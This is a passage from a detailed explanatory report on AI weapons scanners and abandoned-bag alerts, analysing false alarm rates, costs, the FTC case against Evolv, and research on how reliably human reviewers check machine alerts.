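An earlier New York test covered far more people. Jacobi Medical Center, a public hospital in the Bronx, piloted the scanners for seven months in 2022. The journalist Felipe De La Hoz obtained the results through a public records request. Hell Gate's *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before* (2024) reports that the scanners counted 194,000 visitors and raised about 51,000 alerts, a rate of 26%. The rate was at least 25% every month.

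About 43,800 of the alerts were false. Another 7,027 were for law enforcement officers, presumably carrying their service weapons. Only 295 alerts, or about one in 170, found a weapon or other threat on anyone else: 24 guns, 139 knives and 132 items the hospital listed as "other".

The hospital's scanners stopped harmless people more than five times as often as the subway's. Their precision, the share of alerts that were right about the object, was higher (14%, compared with 9% in the subway), but almost entirely because armed officers kept walking through them. Without those officers, the hospital's precision falls to less than 1%.

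Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union called the weapons found "essentially a coincidence", because guards who search that many people are bound to find something. We can't tell from the figures whether he is right, because nobody searched the people who triggered no alert. If the scanners had picked people at random, guards would have found weapons just as often in that group. The hospital could have worked out the detection rate for handguns without any extra searches if it had also logged the armed officers who triggered no alert.

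Schwarz also used the hospital's rate to project a million alerts a day if the subway scanned all its riders. The subway pilot's rate would give about 190,000.

### Baltimore City's mornings

Baltimore City tested Evolv scanners at six high schools before buying them. Baltimore Fishbowl reports more than 73,000 scans and 17,500 alerts, or alerts on 24% of scans. It quotes a district spokesperson as saying that 1% of the alerts, or 10 cases, led to a weapon, but 10 of 17,500 is 0.06%, or one in 1,750.

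By a city council hearing in January 2026, the district had 53 scanners at 27 high schools. WCBM's *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only used at school* reports about 14,000 entries each morning, about 30% of which trigger alerts. That is roughly 4,200 alerts a morning, or 79 per scanner. WCBM attributes these numbers to the six-school pilot, but they probably describe all 27 schools, because at 14,000 entries a day the pilot would have reached its 73,000 scans in just over a week.

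Most of the alerts were for things like laptops, glasses cases and water bottles. District staff told the council that the scanners had detected no guns in the previous school year and one BB gun so far in the current one. At 4,200 alerts a morning, a 180-day school year with no guns detected would have about 750,000 alerts. The staff mentioned only guns, so guards may have found knives.

The absence of guns could mean that students had stopped trying to bring them in, that few ever had, or that the scanners missed some, and a count taken at the door can't show which. Utah's Granite School District makes a stronger claim for deterrence. It told KSL, in *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, that it saw "a strong correlation" between installing Evolv and a drop in weapons on campus. Without a comparison to similar schools that had no scanners, it is hard to know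 how much of the drop the scanners caused.

### Why the rates differ

| Place | Scans | Share of scans that triggered an alert | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York subway, 2024 | 2,749 | 5% | 91% |
| Jacobi Medical Center, 2022 | 194,000 | 26% | 86% |
| Baltimore City, six-school pilot | 73,000 | 24% | 99.9% |
| Baltimore City, 27 schools | 14,000 a morning | 30% | Not given |

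Different sensitivity settings could explain the whole gap between 5% and 30%, since a change of one step on Evolv's scale made nearly that much difference at the school in the company's brief. Hell Gate couldn't find out which setting the hospital used, and the news reports on the subway and Baltimore City don't include the settings used there.

The rate of false alarms also depends on what people carry. High school students arrive with laptops, binders and metal bottles, often all in one bag. Baltimore City's chief operating officer told WMAR that students now take their Chromebooks out of their bags before walking through the scanners. If the 30% was measured after that change, the rate would presumably have been higher without it.

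The share of alerts that are false also depends on how common weapons are among the people scanned and on what the operator counts as a weapon. New York counted 12 possibly legal knives as correct alerts. The hospital counted officers' guns separately, while schools rarely have many armed officers arriving each morning. So the lower share of false alerts at the hospital (86%, compared with 99.9% in Baltimore City) doesn't show that its scanners worked better.

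### Knives that got through

A low alert rate is useful only if the scanner still detects weapons. The most detailed public evidence comes from a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) at the University of Southern Mississippi. NCS4's public report gave Evolv Express 2.84 out of 3. The unpublished version, which IPVM obtained, gave the scanner 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs.

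A sample of 24 with ten misses is small, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to three fifths. IPVM reports a slightly worse result from the same document, saying the scanner detected 53% of knives overall and never detected some types. The scanner did much better on guns, detecting many types every time and very small pistols 92% of the time.

According to IPVM, NCS4 ran the knife test at one of the highest sensitivity settings but did not test laptops, umbrellas or large drinks containers. Such objects cause many false alarms at that setting. A school could easily get worse detection and false positive rates than the report implied.

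Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions when the BBC asked. It said it tells customers about the scanner's limitations and that publishing them would give attackers a "blueprint". That is a reasonable argument for keeping particular knife models secret, but not for hiding the overall detection rate. NCS4 denied that Evolv had edited the report directly, and described its exercises as observation rather than product validation.

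Thomas R. Proctor High School in Utica, New York, was already using Evolv scanners when the NCS4 results became public. In the case mentioned earlier, a 17-year-old stabbed another student several times with a seven-inch knife on 31 October 2022. The district had spent $3.7 million on the system (Education Week, 2023), and a school official had told the board that the scanners would stop all weapons, according to WIBX.

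People in Utica disagreed about what had gone wrong. Bob Cardillo, a board member, told WOUR that the problem was the calibration and not necessarily the machine. Brian Nolan, the superintendent at the time of the inquiry, said the system was not designed to detect knives. What happened next supports both of them to some extent. According to the FTC, staff raised the sensitivity and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%. That figure is presumably a share of people scanned, since the share of alerts that are false is usually far higher. If so, the scanners had been stopping about one harmless student in four when the knife got through.

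The district replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors but could not afford to replace the scanners in its other 12 schools. Staff at those schools later found three more knives, one seven inches long. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* quotes Nolan as saying that people had reported all three and the scanners had detected none. The injured student, Ehni Ler Htoo, sued Evolv, arguing that it had misrepresented the product.

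### The Federal Trade Commission's case

The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, filed a complaint against Evolv in November 2024, alleging that the company had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. The complaint also disputed claims that the scanners were faster and more accurate than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%. The FTC alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings.

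In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives. The FTC says the company acknowledged that the scanners would still miss some knives, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. Evolv also advised schools to use conveyor belts to move harmless items around the scanner, which gives up much of the convenience that set the product apart from a metal detector.

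A second allegation concerned the NCS4 report, which Evolv had called validation by a fully independent third party. According to Ferguson's statement, Evolv allegedly helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a court entered the order on 5 December 2024. The order's text, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), allows Evolv to make claims about its scanners' ability to detect weapons if the claims are not misleading and Evolv has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. Some commentators exaggerated the order's effect, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, which wrote that it blocks Evolv from making any claims about that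 ability.

The order also let schools cancel their contracts if they had signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. A district with 53 scanners, like Baltimore City, would have too many to qualify. Schools that cancelled owed nothing further, but the order gave them no refund.

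Since then, Evolv has listed tests by the Transportation Security Administration, a Homeland Security laboratory and other bodies. The public can't read the reports. Some go only to authorised organisations, and Evolv shows another to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Evolv also says that no universal standard for weapons detection exists, which is true for its kind of scanner. A school that wants to compare products therefore has little information beyond what each vendor agrees to share.

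### Guns that the scanners found

The scanners do find guns in schools. Evolv's *Creating Safer Experiences for Millions Worldwide* lists press reports from March and April 2026, including reports of a loaded gun at Rock Island High School in Illinois and of guns in backpacks at high schools in Nashville and Virginia. Finding each gun could have prevented a shooting, though nobody can tell whether the student intended one.

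Evolv has also claimed that it screened 350 million people in 2022 and detected 176,000 weapons, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). That is about one weapon for every 2,000 people. Even at an alert rate of 5%, guards would have had to check 17.5 million people to find them, or about 100 for each weapon.

In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, schools found three guns in the 2022–23 school year, one of them with a scanner. The district said staff had found the other two before anyone tried to bring them into a building, so one in three is not the scanners' detection rate.

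Whether this is worth 4,200 alerts a morning depends on what each alert involves. A guard who sees a laptop in a student's hand may need a few seconds, while emptying a full backpack takes much longer and holds up the line. Frequent false alarms may also make guards less careful.

### Wi-Fi sensing in a Pennsylvania school

Some developers hope to find concealed weapons without a gate or a line of students. CurvePoint, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, places small sensors near school entrances to measure how people and their belongings alter Wi-Fi signals. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, and the software is trained to detect changes associated with weapons. But Wi-Fi waves are roughly 6 to 12 centimetres long, comparable to the length of a small pistol, which makes it hard to distinguish fine differences in shape.

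CurvePoint looked for 15 school districts to try the system and found six, all in Pennsylvania. One was Hempfield Area, near Pittsburgh, where installation began in December 2025. The district planned to introduce the system at its high school in late September 2026 but put the rollout on hold, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system*.

An AI weapons detector at a Pennsylvania high school had flagged binders, metal water bottles and battery packs as weapons. The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told the Pittsburgh television station WTAE that the system was "not near 95%", according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

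That target would have been a poor one even if the system had met it. If accuracy means the share of people the software classifies correctly, a 95% target allows 100 false alarms a morning in a school of 2,000. Software that never raised an alert would score almost 100%, because almost nobody carries a weapon.

Skip Smith, CurvePoint's chief executive, blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment, and that the company was not currently supporting any operational deployments. That is much more modest than the company's announcement in March of a contract for four doors at another Pennsylvania high school, which promised "real-time threat detection" (CurvePoint, 2026). Neither the company nor the district seems to have published how many alerts the system raised at Hempfield or whether anyone tested it with real weapons.

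The district will get its money back and may test the technology again. Meanwhile, it is keeping OpenGate, a walk-through scanner from another company, and buying more for all five of its elementary schools for $121,000, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026). A spokesperson for the Philadelphia school district, where some schools use OpenGate, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that the scanner does not detect knives.

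## What does a false alarm cost, and who pays?

Most false alarms take up only a few seconds of a reviewer's or guard's time. The burden is greater when a false alarm sets off a response, and much of it falls on people who had no say in buying the detector, such as delayed passengers and students in a locked-down school. The best measurements come from French public transport, where one forgotten bag can stop the trains.

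### A forgotten bag on the railway

The French figures cover abandoned bags regardless of how they were noticed, so they show the consequences of detecting a harmless bag when nobody has found its owner. The consequences are much smaller when software mistakes a bench for a suitcase, because an operator can correct the mistake by looking at the screen.

SNCF counted 20,018 abandoned items in 2022, affecting 26,352 trains, according to Gouffier Valente's report to the Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi relative au renforcement de la sûreté dans les transports* (2024). SNCF's *Bagage abandonné en gare* reports 35,500 trains delayed or cancelled that year and 12 million travellers affected. *Les bagages abandonnés* (2025), by the passenger federation Fnaut, reports far fewer items, with 11,460 in 2023, up from 7,681 in 2019. The counts may differ because some include every item found and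 others only those that triggered a security procedure.

Dividing 12 million travellers by 20,018 items gives about 600 travellers per item. If each lost five minutes, they would lose 50 hours in total, worth €750 at an assumed €15 an hour. Five minutes may be slightly too high, since it implies a million lost hours a year and Fnaut speaks of hundreds of thousands.

Much of the delay comes from waiting for somebody to arrive. In a station, SNCF staff first make announcements asking the owner to come forward. If nobody does, they set up a security perimeter and wait for a sniffer dog team or the police. On a train, they move passengers out of the coach, and the train stops at the next station for the same check. Under a 2022 order, a dog team can spend 20 minutes assessing the item before anyone calls bomb disposal, whose officers may widen the perimeter and halt all traffic.

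SNCF says it takes 19 minutes on average to deal with a bag, while Fnaut says an hour. Both could be right if SNCF includes bags whose owners soon return. The wait can be far longer where specialists are scarce. In *Question sur les bagages abandonnés dans les transports en commun*, a written question to the transport minister in 2023, Meizonnet claimed that bomb disposal teams could take two to three hours to reach stations in medium-sized towns such as Angers.

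Staff on the Paris metro and suburban lines run by RATP dealt with 325 reports of abandoned bags in October 2023, up from 190 a year earlier. Each disrupted service for an hour on average, and disruptions on metro line 3 alone totalled 17 hours that month, according to 20 Minutes' *La RATP tire la sonnette d’alarme sur une épidémie de bagages abandonnés* (2023). In Lyon, one bag at Croix-Rousse station closed a metro line for an estimated two hours, according to Lyon Capitale's *Lyon : perturbation "majeure" sur le métro C*.

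Dogs can shorten the wait. According to Fnaut, dog teams in Bordeaux handled 76% of cases between January and October 2025 and had to call bomb disposal for only 5% of those. RATP's *Operating System Safety RER A line* claims that its teams reach items at Châtelet–Les Halles within three minutes and that delays from abandoned objects have halved. It doesn't give the years compared, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

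RATP has also made its response less disruptive. Under a procedure planned for January 2026, staff can move a train carrying a suspicious bag to a siding, and trains can pass through a station without stopping if the bag is on the platform. CNews' *Bagages abandonnés dans le métro* (2025) reports that the union FO called this a senseless risk while France was at its highest terrorism alert level. The objection has some merit, because a passing train brings passengers close to an unchecked bag. But the change could save more time than a better detector, because even perfect software would still report forgotten bags.

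### Making the owner pay

French law already let operators fine careless passengers €150 at SNCF and up to €375 at RATP. A bill introduced in late 2023 proposed a criminal fine of €3,750 for carelessness that delayed trains, which could be settled for €300. The Senate reduced the maximum for unintentional cases to €2,500.

Three members of the Assemblée, Latombe, Brocard and Martineau (2024), objected to the €2,500 penalty in *Amendement no CL202*, arguing that a heavy fine would not stop people being forgetful and might discourage them from coming back for their bags. The argument is strong, because the easiest way to end an alert is for the owner to return quickly, and an owner who returns is also the easiest person for staff to fine.

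The final law is milder. Journal officiel's *Loi no 2025-379 du 28 avril 2025* (2025) sets the lowest fine for carelessness, a higher one for bags without a name label where labels are compulsory, and the highest for obviously deliberate abandonment. The fines range from €72 to €1,500, according to The Connexion's *Forgetting luggage on French transport can land you a hefty fine*. By the estimate above, a €72 fine, which would not go to the passengers, equals about a tenth of the value of their lost time.

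### Hours of staff time

SNCF's dog teams, each with one handler and one dog, went out 7,599 times in 2023. If every visit took the full 20 minutes, the handlers spent about 2,530 hours on them (7,599 × 20 ÷ 60), not counting travel. Two full-time employees could work that many hours in a year.

However, SNCF had 56 certified dog teams in late 2024, because a dog is useful only if it can arrive quickly. If each handler works about 1,600 hours a year, that is nearly 12 hours of paid time per call-out (56 × 1,600 ÷ 7,599). The teams also carry out preventive searches, so the actual paid time per bag is between 20 minutes and 12 hours.

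Police officers also spend time guarding a bag until specialists arrive. On 30 September 2026, a driver reported a suitcase left on her bus in Saint-Benoît, on the French island of Réunion. *Saint-Benoît : un colis suspect signalé dans un bus* (Imaz Press, 2026) reports that the authorities emptied the bus station and three gendarmerie patrols waited there for bomb disposal. If each patrol had two officers and the wait lasted an hour, it took up six officer-hours. Earlier that day, the island's bomb disposal team had dealt with two empty suitcases.

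The main burden of a false alarm at a walk-through scanner is the guard's search. If each search lasted 30 seconds, Baltimore City's 4,200 alerts a morning would take 35 guard-hours, or about 40 minutes at each of the 53 scanners. If each false alert took one minute, guards at Jacobi Medical Center in New York spent roughly 30 hours on needless searches for every gun they found on someone other than a law enforcement officer (43,800 false alerts ÷ 60 per hour ÷ 24 guns).

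Reviewing camera alerts takes much less time. If the lawyer's figure of 12 false alerts a day in Baltimore County is right, reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes six minutes a day. But a reviewer has to be available throughout the school day. If one person did nothing else for ten hours, the district would pay for 50 minutes of staff time per alert. This is why districts give the job to people with other duties or pay a monitoring company.

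A false alarm takes up far more time if it passes review. If four officers spend 45 minutes at a school of 1,500 students, and the school locks down for half an hour, the alarm takes up three hours of police time and 750 hours of student time. A district that counted only police time would miss nearly all of the time lost.

### Searches, guns and lockdowns

Someone wrongly flagged by a scanner may only have to hold up a laptop, but may also have to empty a bag or be touched by a stranger. The 2025 French law allows SNCF and RATP security staff to pat somebody down if "objective elements" suggest the person may be carrying something dangerous. The person must expressly agree, and the staff member must be of the same sex. But staff can refuse entry to anyone who declines, so a commuter who needs to get to work has limited freedom to say no. The law does not specify whether a software alert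 counts as an objective element.

Few false alarms end with armed officers confronting someone, but those that do can cause far greater harm. Someone in the Kenwood High School student's position risks being shot after a sudden movement, and may remain afraid of the police or the school long afterwards. The average harm per alert hides this, because nearly everyone loses a few seconds while one person bears most of the harm.

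People who report frequent or intrusive police stops also tend to report more anxiety and symptoms of trauma. The stops may not have caused the symptoms, and most of them had nothing to do with weapon detectors. Nobody seems to have studied how people fare after a stop that began with a false software alert.

Most research on school lockdowns is about drills, and its results are mixed. Drills are a poor guide to false alarms, because students usually know that a drill isn't real. During a false alarm, they may spend half an hour believing that somebody is trying to kill them. A district could learn more by surveying students some weeks after a false lockdown and comparing them with students at a similar school that had none.

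### Do false alarms fall equally?

A gun detector's mistakes may affect some groups more than others, even though it doesn't take a person's race as an input. For example, a dark phone may be harder to tell from a gun against dark skin, or the training images may show too few dark-skinned hands. No one appears to have published false alarm rates for these products by skin colour. But the French bag software was particularly likely to mistake homeless people for abandoned objects.

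Where a system is installed can matter more than its software. With alerts on 30% of entries, a student at one of Baltimore City's scanner schools would set off about 54 alerts in a 180-day year, while a student at a school without scanners would set off none. Alerts are probably uneven within a school too, because someone who brings the same metal bottle and binder every day may trigger the scanner every day.

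Later steps can add to the inequality. Suppose one group passes twice as many cameras as another, reviewers are 1.5 times as likely to confirm a doubtful image of someone in that group, and officers are 1.5 times as likely to draw their guns. Members of that group would then have guns drawn on them because of a false alarm 4.5 times as often (2 × 1.5 × 1.5), even if the detector had the same false alarm rate for everyone.

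These ratios are invented, and most of the data needed to replace them are missing. An investigator would need the camera locations, the number of people passing each camera, every reviewer's decision, what the police did, and the race of the people involved. Vendors' totals contain almost none of this. Recording race creates a privacy problem, but an auditor could code a sample of images by race and publish only the totals.

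### Deterrence and earlier warning

Defenders argue that detectors discourage people from bringing weapons at all. This is plausible for walk-through scanners, which everyone can see and which search people's belongings every day. It is less plausible for software on existing cameras, since students may not know it is there and can keep a gun hidden. The threat of arrest may also do little to deter an attacker who expects to die.

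The evidence for deterrence is weak, since neither the New York subway pilot nor Utah's Granite School District had a proper comparison group.

A fall in the number of weapons found could reflect deterrence, missed weapons or chance. A district that finds an average of ten guns a year will find five or fewer in about 7% of years by chance alone.

A district that can't afford scanners everywhere at once could choose at random which schools get them first. It could then compare schools with and without scanners, using anonymous student surveys about carrying weapons and counts of weapons found elsewhere on the premises, so that the result didn't depend on the scanners' own counts. Such a trial could measure the effect on weapon carrying within a few years, but school shootings are too rare for a trial in one district to detect an effect on them.

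The case for earlier warning is stronger in principle, because a camera can detect a gun before anybody calls 911. How much an earlier warning helps depends on how quickly the attacker fires. In a shooting as quick as the one at Antioch High School, it could speed up medical help but would give police little time to stop the attacker. If someone is walking across a car park with a rifle, an alert could give a school time to lock its doors.

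An early alert about a bag may help staff reach the owner before the train leaves, but the French trial has so far produced little evidence of this.

### A bag and a gun in the threshold rule

The table applies the earlier threshold rule, p > C_F / (C_F + C_M), to alerts that go to a reviewer first. The first two rows add up to C_F, and the third is C_M. All the amounts are assumptions, though the bag's €750 comes from the French figures. Each column can use its own currency because the rule depends only on the ratio of the costs.

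| | Forgotten bag | Suspected gun |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a false alarm | €1 | $1 |
| Response to false alarms that pass review | About €0 | $50 (1% of $5,000) |
| Harm a correct alert prevents | €7.50 (1% of €750) | $10 million |
| Raise an alert if p is above | 12% | 1 in 200,000 |

The 1% for bags assumes that one correct alert in a hundred leads staff to the owner in time, which is generous given the French trial. With these costs, the bag software should send an alert only when its confidence score is fairly high, while the gun software should send even very doubtful images to a reviewer. If gun alerts went straight to the police, the threshold would be the one in 2,000 calculated earlier. If one needless armed response in 1,000 also killed somebody, and a life were valued at $10 million, the cost of each false alarm would triple to $15,000 and the threshold would rise to about one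 in 670.

The bag column leaves out bombs. Suppose a correct alert about a bomb would prevent €100 million of harm. If one abandoned bag in ten million held a bomb, this would add €10 to the average benefit of a correct alert and lower the threshold from 12% to about 5%. If one bag in 100,000 held a bomb, which is about one every five years at SNCF's 2022 count, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%, still 200 times the threshold for the gun. The right threshold for bags therefore depends heavily on how often they contain bombs. Meizonnet asked the minister how many of the items destroyed by bomb disposal teams had contained a bomb, and the published answer did not include a number.

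## How reliable are people at checking alerts?

People can usually tell a gun from a phone in a clear picture. But they miss more guns when guns are rare, and a wrong alert can make them think they see something that isn't there. The cost calculations above assume a reviewer who passes 95% of real guns and 1% of false alerts. None of the experiments below measured those rates on alerts from a working gun detector, but each tests part of the reviewer's job.

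### Spotting a gun on camera

In the 2000s, researchers at Loughborough University in England studied how people spot guns on security cameras, as part of MEDUSA, a project to build detection software. They filmed twelve men carrying either a gun or a harmless object such as a two-litre bottle, sometimes in plain view and sometimes hidden. *Exploring essential skills of CCTV operators*, by Blechko, Darker and Gale, reports a test in which eight university staff watched 72 clips with a gun and 216 without. The viewers found more guns and raised fewer false alarms when the object was in view.

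Darker, Gale and Blechko (2008), in *CCTV as an automated sensor for firearms detection*, also tested working camera operators and concluded that they can detect firearms but can watch only a limited amount of video. Their project, MEDUSA, then built an algorithm to find people openly carrying guns. The algorithm "compared favourably" with the operators on the same staged footage, according to *MEDUSA Multi Environment Deployable Universal Software Application*, a page from UKRI, the British public research funder. Image recognition was much weaker then than now, so the operators probably made a fair number of mistakes.

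Barton, Bogar and Kovesdi ran a test that was more like checking a still image from an alert. They showed 20 police officers and 20 civilians photographs of men pulling a pistol, a phone or a wallet from a pocket or backpack. Each photograph stayed on screen for at most one second. The officers identified the object correctly 95% of the time and the civilians 88%.

That is encouraging for quick checks, but half of the photographs showed a gun, and the harmless ones were not images that a detector had mistaken for guns. In the example of 7,000 cameras, even a reviewer who wrongly passed only 5% of false alerts would send about 1,100 a year to the police, compared with 220 at 1%.

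It is also unclear how much police experience helps. In another experiment, experienced officers and trainees watched videos of actors drawing either a weapon or something else, and the officers did not do significantly better. Vendors often advertise their reviewers' careers in the police or the army, but these are weak evidence of how well they judge images.

### Judging behaviour instead of the object

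ZeroEyes' analysts also consider how the person is behaving. People are poor at judging from behavior whether someone is hiding a weapon. Christian Meissner and Dawn Sweet of Iowa State University made videos to test whether police officers could tell that someone was hiding a gun or bomb. The officers did only slightly better than chance, according to *Detecting a concealed weapon or threat is not easy* (2017).

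*The human ability to recognise suspicious activity*, a review by the British security research centre CREST, found 11 studies of how well people recognise suspicious behaviour. Accuracy was around chance, and experts did not do significantly better than novices. Knowing the area may have helped, which somewhat supports Omnilert's argument for reviewers who know the building.

In one test, Blechko, Darker and Gale of the Loughborough team showed 31 people clips of walkers carrying either a hidden gun or a hidden harmless object. The viewers attributed different moods to the two groups, which is weak evidence of a useful signal, but their guesses did not match the moods the walkers reported. In *Skills in detecting gun carrying from CCTV* (Blechko, Darker and Gale, 2008), viewers who were better at reading body language were no better at detecting hidden guns. A reviewer who sees an unclear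 object in someone's hand should therefore be wary of treating a nervous manner as confirmation that the object is a weapon.

Camera operators also get little practice with guns. Darker, Gale and colleagues, in *Can CCTV reliably detect gun crime?*, visited four British control rooms in 2005 and 2006 and attended a licensed training course. Only one hour of the 30-hour course dealt with body language and signs of criminal intent, and control room managers left operators to learn the rest on the job. Of eight operators interviewed, only two had ever spotted a gun crime on camera themselves, and they had seen five cases between them. One case involved boys with BB guns, and another involved boys passing round what was probably a plastic machine gun.

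### When guns are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The less often a tool appeared, the more often people missed it.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The participants almost never reported a tool that wasn't there. When Wolfe and other colleagues repeated the test in 2007 with X-ray images of baggage, people missed 20% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 46% when they appeared in 2%.

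Professional training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested new screeners on five sets of X-rayed bags. Guns, knives and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of them in the fourth set and still did better in the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Practice may explain some of the lasting improvement, since the screeners had worked through four sets by then.

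Some targets were even rarer in a mobile game in which players search X-rayed luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players have less at stake than screeners, but real guns are also much rarer in the camera example, where one alert in 27,600 shows a real gun, than items that appear 0.15% of the time, or about one in 670.

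People in these experiments had to search a cluttered picture, and some probably gave up too soon. A gun reviewer has much less searching to do, because an alert comes with an enlargement of the suspected gun. We therefore can't conclude from these experiments that reviewers will miss three quarters of real guns.

But people also demand stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, and this could affect a reviewer who is looking straight at the object. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people looking for rarer targets found fewer of them, raised fewer false alarms and answered "no" faster. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the explanation that people miss rare targets in moving scenes simply because they stop searching too early.

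Demanding stronger evidence makes sense for a reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible. If one alert in 27,600 is real, the odds form of Bayes' rule implies that this reviewer should pass an image only if it is at least 27,600 times as likely to come from a gun as from a harmless object. But under the harms assumed earlier, the reviewer should pass any image with more than about a one in 2,000 chance of being real, which lowers the required ratio to about 14 (27,600 ÷ 2,000). Two careful reviewers could therefore treat the same blurred image differently if one is trying to be accurate and the other to limit harm. Their instructions need to specify which goal to follow.

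A central monitoring service sees more guns in a year than one school district does, but it also sees more false alerts, so guns may be just as small a share of what its analysts review. The experiments varied that share, not the number of guns seen in a year.

Researchers have tried several ways to help people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of experiments that slowed people's answers, had them search in pairs or changed the mix of targets. People found more of the rare targets only when the experimenters inserted short bursts of images with many targets and told them whether their answers were right, but this also led to more false alarms. A monitoring company could do the same with staged pictures of guns, though it would also alert the police to a few more harmless objects, such as umbrellas.

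### After many false alarms

People who receive many false alarms tend to respond to later ones more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms do more harm than missed alarms. Thirty-two paid students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while also watching a hard-to-read gauge and pressing a key when it left its safe range.

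Each student completed 80 scored trials, 40 of which had a real fault. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded for every fault but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

Dixon and colleagues measured the students' ability to tell faults from normal readings with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"). If H is the share of faults that a person reports and F the share of normal trials in which they wrongly report one, then

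d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A score of zero means that the person is guessing. The last column below converts each score into an error rate, assuming that the person misses faults and reports false ones equally often.

| Alarm | d′ | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 6.5% |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 5.5% |
| Misses most faults | 2.61 | 9.6% |
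| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 15.4% |

The students with many false alarms did worse than both the students with no alarm and those whose alarm missed most faults. Their joystick control was poor even before an alarm sounded, apparently because they kept checking the gauge themselves. However, the difference in joystick performance between the two groups with faulty alarms was not statistically significant.

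This experiment is most relevant to districts that give gun alerts to staff with other duties, because those staff also divide their attention. But a student who saw a fault in half of the trials had much more reason to take each alarm seriously than a gun reviewer has.

Airport screeners face a more similar task. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) gave 122 screeners simulated X-rays and software of varying reliability that marked possible explosives. When the software wrongly flagged 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were correct, the screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on explosives that were hard to see.

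If a gun reviewer did the same, the number of real guns reported to the police in the camera example would fall from 0.76 to 0.4 a year. The drop could be smaller, because a clearly visible gun is easier to recognise than explosives in an X-ray, or larger, because far fewer than 30% of gun alerts may be correct. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond if fewer than half of the alarms are correct, a condition that almost any school with gun detection meets.

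### Following the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. It can make a reviewer confirm a false alert, or make a guard overlook a gun because the software gave no alert. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes in many uses of such software.

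The students in the gauge experiment showed something like this bias. In the group with many false alarms, they wrongly reported a fault in about 35% of trials with a false alarm, but in only about 8% of trials with no fault and no alarm. If the gauge was equally hard to read in both kinds of trial, the alarm made them about four times as likely to report a fault that wasn't there, even though they knew the alarm was unreliable and tended towards false alarms.

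A mark on an image can also draw attention away from a real threat. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional airport screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each screener judged 534 X-ray images of bags and had up to 15 seconds per image. About a quarter of the images contained a bomb, gun or knife, and software put a red frame around anything that looked like explosives.

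The software flagged 75% of the bombs, and 60% of its alarms were correct. One group of screeners saw false alarms only in bags that had a gun or knife in a different spot, a second group saw them only in harmless bags, and a third saw both kinds. Screeners missed more knives when the software had marked the wrong place in the bag.

Someone reviewing gun alerts could make a similar mistake if the software put a box around one student's umbrella while another student in the same frame held a knife. Such cases must be rare. The experiment is still useful evidence about people who check AI detections, because the images were realistic and the participants were working screeners who knew the software could mark the wrong place.

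Huegli and colleagues suggest giving screeners clear instructions or sending every flagged bag straight to a second inspection, so that the first screener cannot dismiss the alarm. This works at an airport, where the second inspection means opening a bag or testing it for explosives. If a school sent every gun alert straight to the police, it would lose human review, the main protection against false alarms. It could instead send every doubtful alert to a second reviewer or to an unarmed member of staff nearby.

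Because real threats are rare, reviewers are more likely to reject an alert, but automation bias makes them more likely to accept it. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger for gun alerts. Reviewers may trust the software too much when they are new and too little once they are experienced.

### What to put on the reviewer's screen

A video clip gives a reviewer more information than a still, such as whether the person lifts the object to their ear. Christina Howard and colleagues compared how camera operators and novices judged suspicious events on video. Howard says in the University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events* that operators seem to choose to look for longer to resolve an ambiguous scene.

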